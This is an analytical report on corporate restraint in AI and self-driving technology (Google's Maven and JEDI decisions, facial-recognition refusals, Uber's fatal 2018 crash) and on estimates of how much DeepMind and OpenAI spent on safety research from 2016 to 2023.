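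Keeping the contract would also have hurt Google. Greene reportedly told the staff meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and Google could not easily replace AI researchers who left. Its managers had pursued the contract and then defended it for weeks, so they would very probably have renewed it if nobody had objected. The decision is strong evidence that many Google employees cared about military uses of AI, but much weaker evidence that the company's leaders did.

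After Google withdrew, the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and in 2024 the data-analysis company Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was much larger, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon wanted a single company to provide cloud computing for the whole department. On 8 October 2018, days before the deadline, Google said it would not bid. It could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI Principles, and it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

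The second reason makes Google's sacrifice smaller. Ten billion dollars over ten years, or $1 billion a year, would have added 17% to the cloud division's 2018 revenue, but only if Google had won, and most observers expected Amazon to win. With a hypothetical 5% chance of winning, Google gave up an expected $50 million a year before expenses. Dropping out also saved it from preparing a bid it would probably lose, and mentioning the principles made the withdrawal look better.

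Google said in 2018 that it would have bid for parts of the JEDI contract if the Pentagon had divided it among several companies, so it evidently did not object to all military computing. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal dispute with Amazon. In December 2022, Google and three other companies won shares of its replacement, worth up to $9 billion. This was consistent with Google's 2018 statement, but it means the refusal lasted about four years.

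Staff protests didn't always work. An open letter in the name of Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, but it bid anyway. In February 2019 other employees demanded that it cancel a contract worth up to $480 million to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Google's staff may have succeeded because Maven was small and embarrassing, and because the company did not yet depend on military revenue.

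### Facial recognition

Google announced in December 2018 that its cloud division would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. Facial recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. Google continued to sell face detection, which only finds the faces in a picture.

This refusal is the best example of restraint among Google's decisions. Staff had not revolted over the product as they had over Maven, and Google made the decision the month before a large coalition of civil-rights groups wrote to Google, Amazon and Microsoft about selling the technology to governments. The product was technically feasible, since Amazon was already selling its own version, Rekognition, to police forces. Google also kept to its refusal, with a narrow exception for a service that recognised celebrities.

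The revenue Google gave up by withholding facial recognition is hard to estimate. One sheriff's office in Oregon was paying Amazon only a few dollars a month for Rekognition, so early police customers brought in almost nothing, though much larger contracts with governments and shops might have followed. Google also had business reasons to be careful with pictures of people, since another failure like its photo software labeling Black people as gorillas would have hurt its other products.

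Microsoft kept selling facial recognition but refused some customers. Its president, Brad Smith, described two refusals at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. Microsoft turned down a California police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. It concluded that the software would lead officers to hold too many women and members of minorities for questioning, because it had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Microsoft also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House did not consider free. It agreed to supply an American prison, where it thought the software's use would be limited and could make the prison safer.

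Microsoft made these decisions because it expected harm, and it gave specific reasons. But Smith named neither customer and gave no prices, so outsiders couldn't check how much business Microsoft had lost. They also couldn't check the "significant" sales that Eric Horvitz said the company had given up on the advice of its Aether committee. Announcing a few refusals is also good publicity for a company that still sells the product to other customers.

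Smith argued that the government should regulate facial recognition because otherwise companies with fewer scruples would take the business. Amazon's conduct supports his argument, since it rejected repeated requests to stop selling Rekognition to the police until June 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd made such sales much harder to defend.

### Uber's self-driving tests

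Uber, the ride-hailing company, was testing its own self-driving cars on public roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was just over 100 metres away and had ample room to stop. Its software had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled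 the car maker's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber relied on a human operator to make up for these limits. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, safety plan or safety manager. It recorded its operators on camera but seldom checked the recordings, and in autumn 2017 it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

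The company kept testing its cars after Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck programme, warned executives and lawyers by email five days before the crash that the cars were routinely having accidents, that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some drivers seemed poorly trained.

Keeping a second person in each car would have cost Uber one more wage per shift, far less than the value of the contracts that Google turned down. Almost any company concerned about safety would have paid it, so omitting the second operator is stronger evidence that Uber lacked that concern than omitting a much more expensive precaution would be.

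Uber stopped its road tests after Herzberg's death, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in every car and drove more slowly. It sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, two years later.

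## Safety spending compared with capability spending

Outsiders can often put a price on a contract that a company turned down. It is harder to find out what a company spent on safety research, because no AI developer published a safety budget before 2020. The share can only be estimated:

safety share = (number of safety researchers × yearly cost of each) / total yearly spending

DeepMind and OpenAI both had to file accounts that give their total spending, but neither published how much went to safety research or to capability research. An estimate for 2016 therefore has to rely on informal enquiries that Sebastian Farquhar made in early 2017. Spending outside safety research did not all go to capability research, since it also paid for rent, lawyers and work on products.

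### Money in the whole field

In his article for AI Impacts, Farquhar added up what organisations worldwide spent to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. His totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.3 million for 2015 and $6.6 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 two nonprofits, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety.

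He assumed that each safety researcher at the companies cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the four to seven full-time equivalents at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain would have cost between $1.2 million and $2.1 million over a full year, or 18% to 32% of the field's total for 2016.

Farquhar warned that spending at the companies may have grown faster than the research, because a researcher who moved there from a nonprofit or university could cost about ten times as much as before. If five people whose work had cost $30,000 a year each took jobs at $300,000, the field's spending would rise by $1.35 million, a fifth of the 2016 total, without anyone new working on safety. He also thought a researcher could conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, in which case the extra money would be well spent.

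Some moves would have raised costs less. MIRI's budget of $1.75 million came to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, though the budget also covered other expenses.

Farquhar called his estimates of company spending very rough and his forecast for 2017 a very loose guess. No company had publicly committed to expanding its safety team. DeepMind alone spent about 33 times his total for 2016, so safety spending would still have been tiny compared with the companies' overall spending even if his totals missed half of it.

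### DeepMind in 2016

DeepMind remained a private British company after Google bought it, and British law required a company of its size to publish accounts. In 2016 it had revenue of £40.3 million and lost £126.6 million before tax, according to Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*. Those figures imply total spending of about £167 million, though the same article puts DeepMind's expenses at £164 million. An earlier article, Business Insider's *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants are willing to spend* (2017), gave £164 million as the loss, apparently by mistake.

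At $1.30 to the pound, £167 million is about $217 million. Three to four safety researchers at $300,000 each would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.2 million, so the safety share was between 0.4% and 0.6%.

The true share was probably lower, because most of these researchers arrived at the end of the year. If one of them worked all year and the others only for the last two months, DeepMind paid for about one and a half years of work, and the share falls to 0.2%.

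A headcount gives a slightly higher answer. Business Insider reported that DeepMind was believed to have between 500 and 600 employees, so three to four safety researchers made up between 0.5% and 0.8% of the staff. The two methods differ because the share of spending depends on the share of staff and on how much a safety researcher costs compared with everyone else:

safety share = (safety researchers / all employees) × (cost of a safety researcher / spending per employee)

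DeepMind spent between $360,000 and $430,000 per employee on all costs, including salaries and computers. Farquhar assumed $300,000 per safety researcher, somewhat less than that average. This may be right if safety researchers used little computing power, but it could easily be too low for researchers whom several companies wanted to hire.

Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that DeepMind also paid its lawyers £658,144 in 2016, up from £144,881 the year before. Quartz thought the likely reason was the dispute over patients' records. The 2016 legal bill, about $860,000, was close to the cost of employing three safety researchers for a year.

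### OpenAI in 2016

OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc* and Siviq, a website that republishes data from American charities' public tax returns (Form 990). Farquhar estimated that OpenAI had between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time equivalents in technical safety. They would have cost between $150,000 and $450,000 a year, or between 1.3% and 4% of OpenAI's spending.

This estimate should also be lower because some people joined partway through the year. Amodei, for example, joined around July. If OpenAI paid for only half a year of safety work, the share was between 0.7% and 2%.

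The range is wide because the team was so small that one extra person could double or triple its budget. OpenAI reported 52 employees for 2016, so safety researchers made up between 1% and 3% of the staff. The 52 includes everyone who worked there at any point that year, so it probably exceeds the number who were there at once.

OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million in 2016, including a $1 million bonus. This was 17% of everything OpenAI spent that year and more than four times the highest estimate of its safety spending.

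OpenAI spent a larger share of its money on safety than DeepMind did, but DeepMind probably spent more in dollars. To devote 10% of its 2016 spending to safety, OpenAI would have needed fewer than four researchers at $300,000 each, while DeepMind would have needed 72. DeepMind could hardly have hired that many, since even in September 2018 the informal count found only 37 people outside MIRI who focused on AI safety. A low share is therefore weaker evidence of indifference at DeepMind than it would be at OpenAI.

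The shortage of researchers doesn't fully excuse DeepMind, since it could have moved some of its own staff into safety or paid universities to train more people. In 2017 it gave universities £8.1 million, or about $10.5 million, the same amount that Farquhar had forecast for all AI safety work worldwide that year. A spokeswoman told Business Insider that the grants supported AI research and carried no conditions. Some of the money may have paid for safety research, but DeepMind did not ask for that.

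### From 2017 to 2019

Both companies then grew very fast. The next table shows their total spending and how much one more safety researcher, at $300,000 a year, would have increased the share spent on safety.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, staff and related costs | £105m | £200m | £398m | £468m |
| DeepMind, total spending | £167m | £336m | £573m | £726m |
| Added by one researcher at DeepMind | 0.14% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
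| OpenAI, pay and benefits | $7.1m | $15.8m | $15.4m | $0.6m (nonprofit only) |
| OpenAI, total spending | $11.2m | $28.7m | $51.5m | $3.3m (nonprofit only) |
| Added by one researcher at OpenAI | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% | Unknown |

DeepMind's totals are again revenue plus losses. *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) gives revenue of £102.8 million and a loss of £470.2 million for 2018. The loss probably includes tax, which would make the 2018 total slightly too high. For 2019, the revenue of £265.5 million comes from Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), and the pre-tax loss of £460.9 million comes from City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. The Standard gives the staff costs for both years.

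DeepMind's spending more than quadrupled in three years. If the cost per person stayed the same, the safety team would have had to grow from three or four people to between 13 and 17 to keep its share of that spending. DeepMind had at least two safety groups by about the end of 2018, so its safety staff may well have grown that much, but there is no good count of the groups' members.

A later count gives a rough upper limit. DeepMind's safety researchers eventually estimated that their teams had 30 to 50 members, depending on the definition. If the teams had already been that large in 2019, they would have made up 3% to 5% of the roughly 1,000 employees that The Standard reported. At $300,000 each, they would have accounted for only 1.0% to 1.6% of spending.

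The large gap between those two results comes from Farquhar's $300,000 figure. By 2019 DeepMind was spending about £726,000 (more than $900,000) per employee, almost two-thirds of it on staff and related costs. If safety researchers' costs rose along with everyone else's, Farquhar's figure was far too low for 2019, and the share of staff working on safety is the better guide to safety's share of spending.

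OpenAI's safety spending in 2017 can be estimated from Amodei's figures. His team had two people that July, or perhaps four on a looser definition. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million, or 2% to 4% of OpenAI's spending that year, which is again lower than their share of the staff.

In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a general support grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support*, the funder expected the main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI, mostly through influence over safety. The money itself mostly paid for capability research. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General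 Support* (2017) explained that most of OpenAI's work at the time was "on advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". Counting the $10 million a year as safety spending would therefore overstate the safety share for 2017, putting it at 35%.

OpenAI's spending rose by 80% in 2018, although its spending on pay and benefits fell slightly. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, it spent $30.6 million on cloud computing that year, about 13 times as much as in 2016. Computing's share of its total spending rose from a fifth to almost three-fifths over those two years. To spend 3% of its 2018 total on safety, OpenAI would have needed about five full-time safety researchers at $300,000 each, but the number it had is unknown.

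Not even total spending is available for Google Brain, because it was part of Google and filed no accounts of its own. Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon published company-wide research budgets, which covered far more than AI.

### When OpenAI's returns stopped being useful

In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit's reported spending fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million because most of its staff had moved to OpenAI LP, not because it had cut its research. OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company, did not have to publish a charity's tax return. When OpenAI announced the company, it said it expected to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers over the following years, almost none of which would appear in the nonprofit's figures.

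Even the $3.3 million is hard to interpret. According to ProPublica, the nonprofit paid nine of its officers and senior staff a total of more than $1.1 million in 2019. But OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists the nonprofit's total pay for 2019 as only $616,000 in its prior-year column. ProPublica's data also list ordinary salaries as −$1.26 million. The most likely explanation is that the new company reimbursed the nonprofit for some of its staff, so the remaining total doesn't measure what anyone spent on research.

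For 2020, dividing the cost of OpenAI's safety teams by the nonprofit's spending would give a misleading result, because the nonprofit was only a small part of the organisation. It had 11 employees and spent $13 million, of which $10 million was a grant to another charity, UBI Charitable. OpenAI as a whole had very roughly 20 people on its safety teams that year. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $6 million, or 46% of the nonprofit's spending.

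### What the returns said about safety

On Form 990, a charity describes its three largest programmes and lists the expenses of each. OpenAI could have used one of these entries for safety, but it reported all its programme spending in a single entry in 2016, 2018 and 2020, so its returns do not show how much it spent on safety research.

OpenAI's 2016 list of accomplishments included several papers, a conference, new software and a set of practice environments for training agents, and ended with "building a safety team". In 2018 OpenAI listed its Charter, a robot hand, its success at Dota 2, two training programmes and testimony to Congress about ethical norms and the future of AI. It did not mention safety research, although it had published its proposal for AI debate that year.

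According to Siviq, OpenAI listed GPT-3, models that generated pictures and music, and a service that let other companies build on GPT-3 for 2020. OpenAI said it reviewed every application built on the service before launch. It also listed Microscope, a collection of images that help researchers understand what individual parts of a neural network do. One of OpenAI's safety teams worked on interpretability, so Microscope can reasonably count as safety research, but OpenAI did not describe it that way.

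A few lines on a tax form are better evidence of what an organisation's managers thought worth reporting than of what its researchers did all year. After 2016, OpenAI's managers mostly reported capabilities work. OpenAI kept safety in its mission statement for much longer. Its early returns gave its goal as helping the world "build safe AI technology", and OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), which covers 2023, gave it as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, omitted the word "safely".

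### How far each assumption moves the result

The estimates for 2016 depend on several choices that reasonable people could make differently. The following table changes one choice at a time.

| Assumption | DeepMind, 2016 | OpenAI, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.4–0.6% | 1.3–4.0% |
| Allow for researchers who arrived during the year | 0.2% | 0.7–2.0% |
| Each researcher cost $600,000 | 0.8–1.1% | 2.7–8.0% |
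| Leave out work on products | 0.5–0.7% | No change |
| Leave out computing | 0.6–0.7% | 1.7–5.1% |
| Count half of the safety work as capability research | 0.2–0.3% | 0.7–2.0% |
| Count 5% of all other spending as safety | 5.4–5.5% | 6.3–8.8% |

The higher cost per researcher, $600,000, is plausible for senior people. OpenAI paid Amodei about $400,000 in 2018, when he was a research director. In 2019 Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability work, received about $430,000 from the nonprofit and a related organisation. Neither figure includes office space or computing. Junior researchers cost less, and OpenAI's average pay in 2016 was about $136,000 per employee, so $600,000 would be too high as an average for a whole team.

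DeepMind's product work hardly affects the estimate. All its revenue in 2016 came from other parts of Alphabet, which used its research for jobs such as cooling data centres. If that work cost as much as it earned, excluding it would lower DeepMind's spending by about a quarter. OpenAI had no products yet, so its spending needs no such adjustment.

Computing matters more, and increasingly so. Much early safety research needed very little. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs about off switches needed none, and Christiano and colleagues spent about $25 on computing for each Atari run. It can therefore seem unfair to compare spending on safety researchers with a total made up largely of computing bills. If OpenAI's cloud computing is left out, each researcher at $300,000 adds 1.4% of its 2018 spending instead of 0.6%.

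However, leaving out computing obscures a decision by OpenAI, which could have spent some of its additional $28 million a year on more safety researchers but bought computing instead. Ignoring computing that the safety team didn't need makes sense when judging how productive the team was, but the full total is more informative about the company's priorities. The adjustment for DeepMind also removes too much, because it subtracts a whole £41.1 million fee that covered property as well as computer systems.

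The last two rows of the table concern research that serves both safety and capability. Learning from human feedback made systems more useful as well as easier to direct. If half the safety teams' work was capability research, the safety share halves, but it falls by at most two percentage points because the teams were so small.

Counting some capability research as safety has a much larger effect on the safety share of spending. Amodei argued in 2017 that safety researchers needed capable systems to study, and other teams at OpenAI built many of the tools they used. If 5% of DeepMind's other spending helped safety in this way, its safety share would rise roughly tenfold, to about 5.5%. OpenAI's would rise to between 6% and 9% under the same assumption.

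The disagreement about whether DeepMind spent almost nothing on safety in 2016 depends mainly on this assumption, because none of the other changes raises the safety share much above 1%. Someone who accepts Amodei's argument can honestly report a figure ten times as high as someone who doesn't. But the 5% is invented, and nobody has shown how to measure the true number. Capability research can also make safety harder by bringing dangerous systems sooner. A full account would subtract that harm, and the result could be negative.

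None of these estimates includes ethics staff. DeepMind had about 700 employees in 2017, and its new ethics unit started that October with eight people, or 1.1% of the staff. If DeepMind still had only four technical safety researchers (0.6%), counting the ethics unit would triple the total. Counting ethics staff makes little difference at OpenAI, which had no comparable unit in 2016. It would matter most at Google and Microsoft, where much of the work on harm was about fairness, but neither company published what that work cost.

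### The computing pledge of 2023

OpenAI did not give a figure until mid-2023, when it pledged 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team meant to prevent AI from disempowering humanity or causing its extinction. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, the team got between 1% and 2%, on the oldest hardware, and OpenAI later dissolved the team.

A pledge like this is much more specific than anything the companies offered before 2020, but outsiders still couldn't check it and learned of the shortfall only because people with inside knowledge revealed it. The promised percentage also needs a date, because if a company quadruples its computing power, a fifth of the original amount is only 5% of the new total.

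The reported shortfall also suggests that headcount can overstate safety's share of spending. In 2022, about 30 of OpenAI's 145 researchers and policy staff, or 21%, worked on alignment. About a year later, the team set up to solve alignment was reportedly getting less than a tenth of that share of the company's computing. If a company spends 60% of its money on computing, and safety research accounts for 1.5% of that spending and 20% of the rest, safety receives about 9% of the total, less than half of what the headcount suggests.

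The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's accounts for 2018, the last full year for which its research spending is public, because OpenAI did not divide its cloud computing bill among its teams. The safety team's share was about $460,000, or 0.9% of OpenAI's total spending, if it used 1.5% of that year's cloud computing, and $6.1 million, or 12%, if it used a fifth.
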